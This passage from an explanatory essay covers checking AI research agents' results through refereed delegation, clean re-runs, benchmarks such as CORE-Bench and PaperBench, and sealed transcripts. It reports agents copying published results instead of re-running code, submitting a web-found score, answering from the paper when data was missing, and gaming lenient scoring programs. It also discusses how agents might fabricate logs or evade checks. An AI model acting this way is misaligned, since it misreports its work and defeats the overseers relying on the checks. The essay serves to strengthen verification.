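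That hope was too optimistic, and other researchers have since published forged proofs that pass tolerance-based checks. Donaghy and colleagues add that such schemes give only probabilistic assurance and could miss a backdoor, hidden behavior that someone can plant with a few training examples. This is the problem of the single fabricated run on a larger scale. Exact replay settles whether a step matches the log, but only for the steps an auditor repeats. If one of Open-1B's 80,957 steps used undisclosed data, an auditor who repeated 1,000 steps at random would have a 1.2% chance of picking it.

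#### Verde

Verde, which Arun and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a different approach, refereed delegation. A customer who can't check a training run pays two parties to carry it out separately. If their final models match, the customer accepts the result. If they differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the run.

Both parties publish hashes of the model's state during training. Suppose the run has 10,000 steps, and the parties agree on the starting state but not on the final one:

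1. The referee compares their hashes at step 5,000. If these match, the dispute must have started later. If they differ, there is a disagreement to find in the first half.
2. She keeps halving the interval, always with an agreed state at one end and a disputed state at the other. After at most 14 comparisons (2¹⁴ = 16,384), she has a single step that both parties began from the same state and finished differently.
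3. The parties list the hashes of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication, in the order in which the program runs them. The referee finds the first operation with matching inputs and different outputs.
4. She recomputes that operation. The party whose output differs from hers loses.

The referee may need only a fraction of a second of computing to settle a dispute about weeks of training, but the customer pays for the training at least twice. Both parties also have to use bitwise reproducible software, because otherwise rounding alone would give two honest parties different hashes. Training Open-1B with such software was at least five times slower than with PyTorch. Five of Verde's nine authors also worked on Open-1B, so they have an interest in its adoption.

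Verde works only if at least one party is honest. If both parties cheat in the same way, or use the same faulty code, the referee has no disagreement to examine. Verde would be excessive for the invented agent, since the evaluator can repeat the three reported runs for $18. It makes more sense for a large job that the customer doesn't have the hardware to repeat.

### When do random checks deter cheating?

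Someone who expects a check may decide not to cheat, in which case checking a few results protects the others too. In the simplest model, a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if someone does. With a probability p of detection, cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or L > G × (1 − p)/p

If one result is fabricated, a random sample of 20 gives a p of 10%, so the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. If ten are fabricated, p is 66%, and a penalty of just over half the gain is enough. Random checks therefore work best against large-scale fabrication, while deterring someone from changing a single number takes a very heavy penalty. If the evaluator always re-runs the headline results, even a small penalty should make falsifying them pointless, as long as she can recognize a false score.

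Xu and Yang expect a similar effect among scientists, arguing that as automation makes checks easier, authors will anticipate being audited and write their code more carefully. This is plausible, but they offer no data, and Eubank's experience suggests otherwise. The authors in his sample knew that the journal would run their code, and 14 of the 24 papers still contained results that didn't match the code's output.

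The likely reason is that most of these problems were accidents. Eubank found that authors had usually changed their code and forgotten to update the paper, or had miscopied a number. The threat of a check does little to prevent errors that people don't know they have made. If a journal with the same error rate published 40 papers a year and checked four at random, about 21 of the unchecked papers would still contain a mismatch. Random checks can therefore replace universal ones for guarding against fraud, but not for correcting papers.

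It's also unclear whether an AI agent responds to penalties. The owner can stop using it, but the agent has no salary or reputation to lose in the ordinary sense. I would rely on the penalty to influence the agent's developer or owner, and use the random sample mainly to find false results.

### Who should pay?

The organizations that publish the research pay for most journal checks. The Midwest Political Science Association covers the cost for the *American Journal of Political Science*, whose editor warned that other journals may not be able to afford the same policy. The AEA funds its own lab, but the AEA Data Editor expects budget cuts in the coming years. The current budget also can't be used for similar work at less prominent journals.

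When a journal re-runs a paper, that journal pays but every reader benefits. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, call this a collective action problem and want the US government to solve it with a three-year, $10 million pilot program. The National Science Foundation would provide $3 million a year, and the government's chief technology officer would supply another $1 million in cloud computing credits. AI agents would re-run papers when authors submit them, look for coding errors, and give each part of the analysis a green, amber or red badge. The program would start with 50 journals and 2,500 papers in the first year, and aim to have checked 15,000 papers by the third.

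That comes to about $667 per paper, including the cost of building the system. This is far more than Eubank's $180, but the software could still be used after the pilot. The computing budget looks tight for machine learning. Divided equally, the credits come to $67 per paper, or 22 GPU-hours at $3 each. That would cover the invented agent's six headline runs but not all 200, and it would be far too little to repeat Open-1B. Brodeur and Barbarioli also plan to use volunteer graduate students for quality control, so the students would bear part of the labor cost.

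After the pilot, Brodeur and Barbarioli expect publishers to pay modest fees, universities to contribute computing, and companies to fund specialized tools. The AEA's experience gives some reason to doubt this, since its established program still faces cuts after thousands of completed checks. A stronger part of the plan is that federal agencies would accept the badges in grant reports from the second year and require them from the third. Researchers would then need the badges to keep their funding, which would give universities and publishers a much better reason to pay.

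The owner of a privately run research agent wants to know whether its result is true. Checking the headline runs takes 12 GPU-hours, compared with the 400 the agent has already used, so the owner should budget for the check before the project starts. If the owner also wants outsiders to believe the result, he can still pay for the check, but someone else should choose the evaluator and the random sample.

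## Can AI agents do the re-running?

AI agents can re-run most published code if the files are complete and the code needs only modest computing power. They are less reliable when a run fails, because an agent that can find the published number may report it as if the code had produced it. Anyone who uses an agent to check results therefore needs to see how it got each number.

### CORE-Bench, from its release to "solved"

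CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues released in 2024, shows roughly how fast agents have improved. Its test set has 45 tasks, each based on a paper whose code the designers had already managed to run. At the easiest of its three levels, the agent only has to interpret results. At the hardest, it gets the code, the data and a README file, but no container or run script. It has to install the software, work out which scripts to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy or the label of the highest line in a plot.

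The leaderboard for the hardest level, *CORE-Bench Hard*, covers models from several companies. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) solved 17 of the 45 tasks at best, Claude Opus 4.1 (August) solved 23, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) solved 28, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) solved 35.

That last jump came partly from the agent's scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks in a scaffold that Nicholas Carlini had built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but no more than 19 in any of its other runs on the leaderboard. The team behind the leaderboard then graded that run's answers by hand, which raised its score to 43, and declared CORE-Bench solved. The run cost $87 in model fees, or a little under $2 per task.

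### Errors and shortcuts in the tasks

A benchmark needs checking if hand-grading adds eight correct tasks to a score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked CORE-Bench, with several of its original designers on the team. They used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then read the flagged logs themselves. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had at least one problem.

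Seven of the 15 faulty tasks had grading errors, such as rejecting an unrounded answer because the expected one came from a figure with rounded labels. Four were impossible, for instance because a dataset was no longer online. Three had unclear questions. In the last, the answer key gave the lowest value on an axis instead of the highest, which was what the question called for.

Some faults came from variation between runs. One answer had looked fixed because three runs during construction had all produced it. Several agents later "failed" the task without any visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change. Another answer depended on whether the agent used Python 3.6, as the original runs had, or Python 3.12.

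The shortcuts let an agent answer without re-running the experiment. Often a file in the artifact already contained the result. One task asked how many counter-arguments a study's defenders had offered, and an agent could count the rows in a table. Another asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colors. These problems were hard to notice in 2024, when agents commonly got stuck installing software before a shortcut could help.

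Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the resulting set, and several other agents solved 38. The shortcuts therefore can't explain the high scores, although the test is small and the 95% confidence interval for the top agent's score starts at 91%. Two agents also got full marks on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from physics and engineering.

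Results still depended heavily on the scaffold. At the same reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks using Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, but only 51.3% using CORE-Agent, the scaffold with which Opus 4.6 got its perfect score. GPT-5.1's results differed greatly even between two versions of Codex CLI. A report of an agent's re-run should name the scaffold and its version as well as the model.

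#### How the agents failed

Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, but only 67.8% of the time when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own version, which is no longer a re-execution. The agents may have turned to rewriting on harder tasks, but the pattern was similar on tasks where both approaches occurred.

In one failed run, GPT-5.4 found an empty input folder because the links to the data were broken. With the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 repaired the links, but GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a score from the wrong experiment. If it had picked the right score, an automatic grader that compared only the final answer would have marked it correct.

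An agent's own confidence doesn't help to find such cases. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked for a confidence rating after every task. The average rating was 32.1%, although 93% of the runs passed, and no agent's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing. The ratings fell as more commands failed during a run, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

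### Artisan: making the agent write a script

Baek and Pradel's Artisan, the agent that writes scripts to regenerate tables, deals with copying more directly. Its output is a script that a person can read and run again without the agent. The process has five steps:

1. A program replaces the digits in the paper's table with question marks, so 15 becomes "??". The agent sees the layout of the table but not the values.
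2. A download tool fetches the artifact and finds its README file. The agent then explores the files and tries commands.
3. The agent writes a script that should regenerate the table. A second language model helps to put the program's output into the table's layout.
4. An output judge, which is an ordinary program, runs the script in a fresh container. If some numbers don't match, it shows the agent the correct entries and keeps the others hidden.
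5. A method judge, which is a language model, reads the script and classifies it as a full reproduction, a last-mile reproduction or a copied result. Artisan rejects copied results and sends the agent back to try again.

Baek and Pradel tested this on 60 tables from 23 software engineering papers. With GPT-5.1 as the model, Artisan produced a working script for 44 tables, 24 by full reproduction and 20 by last-mile reproduction. The average cost was $0.45 and the average time was 48 minutes, including the experiments' running time. The simpler agent that Artisan builds on produced working scripts for 14 tables with the same model.

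#### How often agents copy

Without the method judge, the number of copied results rose from 2 to 21, and the number of valid scripts fell from 44 to 27. The output judge was still running in that test, but copied numbers pass its check.

Baek and Pradel also examined how agents had copied results in a sample of 30 scripts. In 12, the agents took the results from a file in the artifact, and in 7, from the saved output of a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results). In another 7, they converted the paper's PDF to text and extracted the table, which bypassed the question marks. In 3, they inferred the values from the surrounding text of the paper. One agent found a preprint online and downloaded it. Blocking every such route in advance would be very hard, so it makes sense to inspect the finished script.

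The method judge caught 27 of the 30 copied scripts and wrongly flagged 2 of 60 genuine ones. One of those two ran an analysis that wrote a results file and then printed the file. The judge only reads scripts and can't run them, so it couldn't determine that the file was new. Deleting all stored results before the run would settle many such cases, because a script that needs them would then fail. The judge was worse at telling the two valid methods apart, and it labeled 11 of 30 last-mile scripts as full reproductions.

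Even when the published values are hidden from the agent, feedback can still push it to match them. One table in the paper gave p-values adjusted for the number of tests, but the artifact's code saved the unadjusted ones. The output judge rejected the agent's first script, so the agent looked further, added the adjustment and passed. This change was justified because the paper did use adjusted values, but the same feedback would also reward an unjustified change that happened to give the published numbers. A passing script shows that some analysis of the files produces the table, and a person has to read the script to see whether that analysis is the one the paper describes.

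#### What Artisan can't check

The test covered papers that were easier than most to reproduce. Baek and Pradel started with 114 papers from 2024 whose artifacts held both the Available and the Reusable badge. They dropped 42 that didn't use Docker, 9 that relied on commercial or other non-public services, and 19 that needed GPUs or other special hardware. They dropped another 21 that exceeded a budget of eight hours per paper or had no table the researchers could reproduce in that time, which left 23.

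Artisan also requires exact matches, so it can handle only deterministic results. Baek and Pradel note that it couldn't reproduce their own paper, because a language model's output varies. It couldn't re-run the invented research agent's training either, both because the runs need a GPU and because they may not repeat exactly. A version that accepted results within a tolerance could deal with the second problem. For now, Artisan could do only a last-mile reproduction of the agent's table.

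#### The 20 errors

Despite these limits, Artisan was useful for finding errors. With its help, Baek and Pradel found 20 mismatches between papers and artifacts in 13 of the 23 papers, all of which held the Reusable badge. In nine cases, the public files differed from the ones used for the paper. Five were mistakes in copying numbers into the paper, one of which turned 8.58 × 10⁵⁰⁶ into 8.13 × 10²⁸⁵⁹⁶⁰. Four were rounding errors, and two were faults in an artifact's code or data.

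Baek and Pradel reported the 16 errors that weren't due to rounding, and the papers' authors confirmed 14 of them. Six of the original 20 errors were in papers Pradel co-wrote.

### When the right answer is "No Data"

CORE-Bench and Artisan's test set consist only of results that someone had reproduced, so an agent that always returned the expected number would get full marks. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues) also includes some results that nobody could reproduce from the files provided. In ten of its 221 tasks, which come from 54 papers, necessary data are missing and the correct answer is "No Data".

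Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, averaged over three runs, and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 62.1% and 35.8% on the same two measures, even though it had extra instructions for fixing broken software. It often stopped when a package was missing or a file path was broken.

In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, the same OpenAI model had solved 97.4% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks. The two studies tested agents on different papers and under different working conditions. Nadgir and colleagues gave their agents full access to the web and the file system, while Alizadeh and colleagues confined theirs to one folder and blocked web searches. A low score in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the work.

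Both agents correctly answered "No Data" on all ten impossible tasks when they had only the code and data. With the paper's PDF also in the folder, Claude Code's accuracy on those tasks fell to 63.3% (11 wrong answers in 30 attempts) and Codex's fell to 90.0%. The agents tended to take the number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis couldn't run.

In a third test, the agents had the PDF and a prompt that asked them to try alternative analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell further, from 90.0% to 60.0%. Claude Code scored 70.0%, close to the 63.3% it got with the PDF and an ordinary prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues report this as a fall from 100%, but the 100% comes from runs without the PDF. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten tasks, but the danger of showing an agent the published results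 is fairly clear.

Withholding the paper would be simplest, but having it helps the agent. Codex failed to produce an answer on 12.2% of tasks with the PDF and 17.8% without it. A reasonable compromise would be to give the agent the method description with every result removed, including those in the abstract and discussion. If the invented agent's evaluator uses a second agent to re-run the code, she should likewise keep the 84.2 out of its folder and compare the numbers herself.

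None of the ten impossible tasks covers the case that matters most to someone checking for errors, in which the code runs but its output contradicts the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues had run the code themselves and dropped results that didn't match. Their benchmark tests whether an agent notices missing data, but not whether it would report a mismatch.

### Can an agent award badges?

An artifact evaluation committee has to judge more than whether a re-run reproduces a number. Wu and colleagues built ArtifactCopilot to recommend the ACM's Available, Functional and Reusable badges, but it doesn't consider the Reproduced badge.

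ArtifactCopilot works through an artifact in a fixed order. It checks that the files are accessible, reads the documentation, sets up the software, and runs a representative part of the experiment. It then looks for a link between the output and the paper's claims, and tests whether the artifact works on a new input or setting. At the end of each phase, a separate checker compares the agent's conclusions with its logs, and the agent has to revise any that the logs don't support. Fixed rules then turn the results into a badge. Stored results don't count toward the Functional badge, because the agent has to produce valid output itself.

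Wu and colleagues compared the agent's recommendations with human decisions on 60 artifacts. The agent chose the same badge level 70.56% of the time, averaged over three runs, at $0.125 per run. Codex got 67.78% with the same scoring guide and phase instructions, but only 39.44% with just the ACM's official policy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the agent exactly what to check. The people who made the human decisions had helped design the guide, so the agent might agree less often with another committee.

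It mostly erred by scoring artifacts too low. When it recommended at least Functional, the humans agreed 98.55% of the time, but it withheld that rating from about three in ten of the artifacts they had passed. It sometimes lowered the score after one documented way of running the code hit a technical problem, while Codex went on to find another way that worked.

A committee could save time by accepting ArtifactCopilot's passes and reviewing only the other artifacts. Humans judged 34 of the 60 artifacts to be at least Functional, and the agent found about 24 of those with hardly any false passes. People would still have to review the remaining 36 or so. The committee might also want to run the agent more than once, since it gave the same badge in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts.

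### Do agents help people who re-run papers?

Two randomized experiments have compared people working with and without AI, and their results seem to conflict. Nadgir and colleagues found that help from an agent cut the time needed by more than half. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, found no measurable advantage from AI assistance.

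| | Nadgir and colleagues | Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT, February–November 2024 |
| People | 5 evaluators | 288 researchers in 103 teams |
| Papers | 20 in machine learning and social science | 12 in social science |
| Work | Reproduce one result per paper | Reproduce a few results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two further tests |
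| Time limit | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Result | Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long | Reproduced: 94% without AI, 91% with AI assistance, 37% with AI in charge |

In the first experiment, each paper had at least one attempt with the agent and one without, by different people, for a total of 25 sessions of each kind. Five of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of those with it did, so the true time saving may be larger than measured. In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent did all the work once someone had started it. Evaluators said it helped set up the software in every session.

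The evaluators co-wrote the study, so they knew what it was testing and may have hoped for a particular result. They chose papers whose code would need less than 45 minutes of computing, and the machine-learning papers had all won awards. Nadgir and colleagues had no independently verified results to compare with, so the experiment shows that people finished sooner with the agent, but not that they were right as often.

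In the second experiment, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned teams to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT leading the work under limited human oversight. Teams without AI and teams with an assistant did about equally well on most measures, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors, such as badly merged datasets and control variables in the code that didn't match the article. The AI-led teams reproduced far fewer results, found fewer errors of every kind and took longer.

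Much of the difference between the experiments probably comes from the tools. Results from a 2024 version of ChatGPT are a poor guide to what an agent can do when it can install software, run code and fix its own mistakes for an hour. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call the 37% a likely lower bound on what AI can do. That figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 19 of 25 sessions that GPT-5.4 completed alone, because the tasks were different and an agent can finish a session without getting the right number.

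The two experiments also differed in how much AI could help. In 2024, teams without AI already reproduced 94% of their results, so an assistant had little room to improve on that. Each team had up to seven hours, usually three people, and a paper that used the team's preferred software. Evaluators in the other experiment worked under a three-hour limit and had to set up unfamiliar code, which is where agents seem to help most.

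Better models may not fix the problem with catching errors that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found. Someone who re-runs a paper by hand has to read the code to get it working, and may notice a bad merge on the way. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment didn't measure this kind of benefit. But ChatGPT may simply have given the 2024 teams bad advice. If so, a newer model might do better. A journal could have an agent re-run the code and a person read the code for errors without seeing the agent's report, though neither experiment tested this.

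## How are the experiments of an AI research agent re-run in a clean environment?

An evaluator takes a frozen copy of the agent's code and data, rebuilds the software on a new machine, deletes all stored results, and runs the experiment again where the agent can't interfere. Conference committees do much the same with human authors' artifacts, but they can usually assume the authors want an honest check. With an agent, it's safer to assume the code might have been written to pass the check even if the logged results are wrong.

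There is also far more to check. According to He and colleagues, OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every workday of human research labor. The invented agent made 200 training runs for one small table, and it could have written its report minutes after the last one finished. Such a prompt report helps the evaluator because the machine, the dataset and the library versions all still exist. The owner can refuse the report until the files for a re-run are complete.

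Agents may also be under pressure to produce good numbers. Training that rewards high scores favors whatever raises the score, including tampering. Even an instruction to improve a score may be enough to lead an agent to tamper. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents work on problems whose answers a program can score. The agents gamed lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of the search.

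### The procedure

Suppose the evaluator wants to check the invented agent's scores of 84.0, 84.2 and 84.6, and the baseline's 83.2.

1. Freeze the code and data. When the agent submits its report, the owner copies the code, data, settings and logs to storage that the agent can't change, and records a hash of each file. This guards against code that the agent edits after the run and logs that it replaces once the check begins. The evaluator should also download the public test set from its original source, in case the agent dropped the hardest questions from its own copy.
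2. Rebuild the environment. The evaluator builds a new container from a written list of packages and versions instead of using the agent's image. This guards against a score that depends on an undeclared change, such as an edited scoring library that counts blank answers as correct.
3. Delete stored results and caches. She removes predictions, score tables, checkpoints and processed datasets from her working copy, and keeps only the raw inputs. She then cuts off internet access, since the script could otherwise download a finished model. This guards against copied results and files left over from earlier attempts.
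4. Run the code under an account that the agent can't write to. The agent's script can write to one output folder, while the scoring program, the test answers and the log of the re-run belong to a separate account that the script can't access. This guards against a script that looks up the answers or changes its own score. The evaluator should also record the running time, because a two-hour training run that finishes in four seconds needs explaining.
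5. Repeat with new seeds, chosen after the freeze. This guards against an agent that tried 100 seeds and reported the best three. If different seeds give exactly the same predictions, the code is probably ignoring the seed or copying stored answers.
6. Compare the results by a rule fixed beforehand. The owner stores the rule with the frozen files in step 1, which guards against a verdict that someone chose after seeing the numbers.

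Deleting files doesn't remove a score that the agent typed into the source code. If the model trains from scratch, the evaluator can test for this by shuffling the correct answers in the training data and running the script again. A model trained on shuffled answers should do little better than guessing, so a script that still reports the original score isn't learning from that data.

### PaperBench and PaperBenchX

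Benchmarks for research agents already use parts of this procedure. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to rebuild the experiments without looking at the original code. The agent attempts what the ACM calls a replication, and the people running the benchmark then re-execute the agent's attempt.

Each agent has to submit a script called reproduce.sh that runs everything. When the agent finishes, the operators copy its files to a fresh virtual machine with an A10 GPU, run the script there and save a log. A language model then grades the submission against criteria that the papers' authors helped to write. There are 8,316 criteria in all. Each one covers whether the code implements a method correctly, whether an experiment ran, or whether its result matches the paper. To judge whether a result matches, the grader looks only at the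 script, its log and any files that the re-run created or changed, so a table of results that the agent left in the folder earns no credit.

The grader can still accept fabricated results, because it doesn't see the rest of the source code when it judges a match. If reproduce.sh called a program that wrote hard-coded numbers into a new file, that file would count as output from the re-run. The criteria for the code should catch this, but the false match could still earn some credit.

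The best agent tested in PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. PaperBench also has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, which skips the re-run and grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev. A formula in the paper relating the two versions predicts that o1 would score about 25% on the full benchmark, though the correlation behind the formula is weak. The difference suggests that grading an agent's code without running it can give much too high a score. It doesn't measure cheating, since code can look right and then crash or give the wrong result.

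The submitted scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours. They were quick to re-run, probably because the agents had attempted only a small part of the papers' computation.

Those scores are too old to indicate what current agents can do. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has more recent results from a similar test, though its 93 tasks come from other fields, such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. Its operators delete all generated output, refresh the container, restore only the submitted files and run them without internet access. They themselves record the running time and the hashes of the source files. Before accepting a task, they put an expert's solution through the same process to check that the task doesn't depend on a forgotten file.

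GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59%, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent passed it. Agents often got the software running but still fell short of a full reproduction. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% for both setting up the scientific model and running it, yet only 53 of these counted as full reproductions. The other 251 fell short mainly in showing that the output supported the paper's claim. In some other failures, cached results interfered with the re-run.

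GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, graded all the submissions with the help of fixed checks. It was also one of the models being graded, so the top of the ranking could be slightly biased. In its comparison of benchmarks, *PaperBenchX* lists PaperBench as having no check by re-running, which contradicts Starace and colleagues' description of re-running code on a fresh machine.

### Which research agents run the experiment again?

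Some research agents check their numbers only against their own records. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns raw data into a finished manuscript. Ordinary code checks that the reported analysis ran and that each number comes from a recorded output. This would catch a language model that writes 82.4 when the log has 84.2, or that invents a result. But it can't show whether a second run would give the same result, and numbers copied correctly from a faulty run would still pass.

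The value of such a check depends on who can change the records. *ReasFlow* keeps its experimental logs in a project workspace where users can edit them at any time, which helps them work together but makes the logs weaker evidence.

*RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. A language model grades the bundle of files saved from each run, and a paper with no bundle scores zero. The project's repository includes the bundles, so someone else can repeat the grading, which is only the last step of the check.

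Checking records is still worthwhile because it takes little compute and finds real errors. He and colleagues applied their tool, ARATEST, to 243 claims in 33 structured research records. It could test only 54 of the claims and produced a result for 40, eight of which contradicted the stored evidence. Two of the eight were errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. When the researchers planted 553 errors in tables of results, ARATEST found all of them, while two language-model judges found 342 and 319. An owner could run this kind of check on every report before using any GPU time, but a report with no flagged errors may contain claims that the tool can't test.

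In ARATEST, a second agent re-runs the released code. If its results contradict a claim, that is only a reason to investigate, because the agent may have run the wrong experiment.

The Infinity Machine routinely re-runs its agents' work. The kernel, a part of the system that the agents can't write to, scores every solution in its own sandbox. For machine-learning tasks, it retrains the model from the submitted code. In one task, agents tried to bring a small language model closer to GPT-2 and closed 24% of the gap. This check is independent of the agents, but Ganesan built both their system and the kernel, so outsiders would still have to run the code to check the results independently of him.

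### What missing seeds and traces prevent

Outsiders who try to re-run an agent's experiments will often lack the necessary records. Of the 24 autonomous research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 20 (83%) released their code but only nine (38%) released seeds or execution traces. Releasing either seeds or traces was enough to be counted, so fewer than nine may have released both.

With the code alone, the evaluator can test the method on new seeds but can't repeat the original runs. Suppose her new runs average 83.5 and the average in the agent's log is 84.27. Without the original seeds, she can't easily tell whether the agent was lucky, used different settings or made up the scores. A deterministic mode won't help, because she doesn't know which run to repeat. Without a trace, she also can't tell how many runs the agent tried before it chose three to report.

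The survey is small, and five of its 24 systems come from neighboring fields such as chemistry. Two predate language models. The survey's figures for released files are probably more reliable than its others, because a second reader agreed with them more often than with the ratings of autonomy or novelty checks.

An agent's records should include the seeds, because software launches every run and can save the seed, command and settings automatically. The owner should require this logging before the project starts.

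### Experiments that call hosted models

An experiment that sends questions to a commercial language model may not be repeatable even with perfect records, because the provider can change or retire the model. So a different score on a re-run isn't much evidence against the original one. The evaluator can still check the analysis of the saved answers and test whether the finding holds for current models.

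Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, kept the records needed for both while testing whether language models notice that an inherited note is out of date. Each model could look up two source records before making a decision. In one condition, it chose both records itself. In the other, Nakayashiki made sure that one was the record that corrected the note. The decision agreed with the corrected record in 34 of 150 cases in the first condition and 145 of 150 in the second, a difference of 74 percentage points.

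Nakayashiki stored every prompt, response and score, and used a fixed rule to score each decision by the action the model chose. Someone with these files can recount the 34 and the 145 without calling a model, even years later. The recount would expose a miscount or a missing response.

Saved prompts can also reveal a badly designed experiment. In one version, a supply contract was due to expire in three days, but a new supplier needed six weeks to start. When models kept their old plan despite seeing the correction, 17 of 20 explanations mentioned the deadline. Nakayashiki noticed the problem after analyzing the results. Rerunning the original prompts would have repeated the mistake. He reran the experiment with the sentence fixed, and the difference between the conditions rose from 61.3 to 73.3 points.

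In a later experiment, Nakayashiki mixed the two conditions in one random schedule and saved the identifiers that the provider returned with each call. A model update would then affect both conditions about equally. If he had run them on different days, an update in between could have looked like an effect of the experiment. The difference between conditions was 80.7 points in this experiment and 62.0 points in another with ten other models. For a hosted model, it therefore seems more sensible to check whether the difference appears again than to expect the same score. An owner who needs an exact re-run should use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy.

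#### What saved transcripts can prove

A transcript supplied by the agent could also be invented or edited. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a program that makes later edits detectable. It saves each model call or tool use with a hash that depends on its input and on the previous step. It then combines all the steps and their results into one final hash, which changes if a saved answer is changed. Syed and Silaghi altered saved records in 1,470 ways, and the program detected every change, with no false alarms on 120 controls.

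Pollard can also replay a run by returning the saved answers without calling the model. In the invented example, this would let the evaluator test the rest of the agent's code. If the same answers no longer produce a score of 84.2, something in the processing or scoring has changed.

Someone other than the agent has to hold the seal from the time of the run, because an agent that controls both the transcript and the seal can rewrite the transcript and calculate a new seal. Even then, the seal shows only that the transcript hasn't changed since the run. It can't show that the answers came from the named model, and the transcript will be missing any calls the agent made outside Pollard. The provider's billing records could help, since they should show roughly how many calls the agent made.

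### Results that carry their own proof

Some results don't need a re-run because anyone can check them directly. One of the Infinity Machine's problems was to find a large set of strings, each 16 symbols long, that stay distinguishable even if any two symbols are deleted from each. The agents found a set of 223, which equals the public record. A short program can confirm that the set is valid by comparing all 24,753 pairs, regardless of how long the agents searched, which seeds they used or whether their logs are accurate.

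The same applies to some of the system's new results. Its agents wrote a particular quantum state as a sum of ten simpler states, where the best published solution used 12. A program confirmed the sum with exact arithmetic, which proves that ten states are enough but doesn't rule out a sum of fewer.

The verifier has to be correct. In three runs, agents chose the problem and wrote the verifier. The kernel tested each verifier on cases with known answers, and a second agent tried to make it accept wrong answers. After the search, a third agent wrote its own checker without seeing the first one. In one of these runs, the scoring still ranked worse results higher, and none of the checks detected the error. A person should therefore read the verifier, which is much shorter than the code for a typical experiment.

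Mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose are harder to check, and *ReasFlow* acknowledges that there is no reliable way to check them automatically at scale. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper.

An evaluator can't confirm most machine-learning claims just by checking a trained model. If the hypothetical agent handed over its model, the evaluator could quickly confirm that it scores 84.2. But the agent claims that its new method tends to produce better models than the baseline, and only more training runs can test that.

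### Making re-execution a condition for reward

When training research agents, developers could reward the score from a clean re-run on new seeds instead of the score in the agent's log. Fabricating a log would then not increase the reward, and a lucky seed wouldn't help much.

Re-running every experiment could double the computing cost of training, so a developer might check only some reports. Suppose the reward equals the claimed gain. Honest work earns the invented agent 1.07, but it could make up a gain of 3 points. If the developer re-runs 10% of reports and deducts a penalty L for each fabrication, making up the result earns on average

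0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × L = 2.7 − 0.1L

This is less than 1.07 only if L is greater than 16.3. If the developer re-runs half the reports, a penalty of 0.9 is enough. Penalties should work better during training than with an agent already in use, because training adjusts the model to earn more reward. But a heavy penalty could teach the agent to avoid useful experiments with variable results, especially if the developer treats every mismatch as a fabrication.

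None of these systems provides direct evidence that such training makes reports more accurate. The Infinity Machine comes closest, since it uses the kernel's scores to decide which search strategies to try more often, but this doesn't change the underlying model. Ding and colleagues describe theorem-proving models that developers trained with a proof checker, where the check is exact and needs no repeated experiment.

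Rewarding the re-run score would also give the agent a reason to cheat in the code instead of the log. If the agent adds test questions to the training data, every re-run will reproduce the inflated score. The Infinity Machine partly addresses this, for tasks that allow it, by judging the final result on hidden data that no agent sees. A developer who rewards re-run scores would need a similar hidden test and would have to replace it if the agent began to learn its contents from the rewards.

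## What does a successful re-run still miss?

Even a genuine re-run that matches the logged results exactly will miss faults in the original data, code or reasoning, because both runs share them. A stricter procedure can deal with copied results, or with a tolerance so wide that a re-run passes although the reported gain has disappeared, but the shared faults would remain.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an AI agent using an OpenAI model choose its own research questions, carry out the studies on public data and write the papers. A reviewer agent using Anthropic's Claude re-ran all five first drafts and recovered the reported numbers each time, regenerating one paper byte for byte. It gave every draft 5 out of 5 for verifiability, but recommended major revision for four and minor revision for the other.

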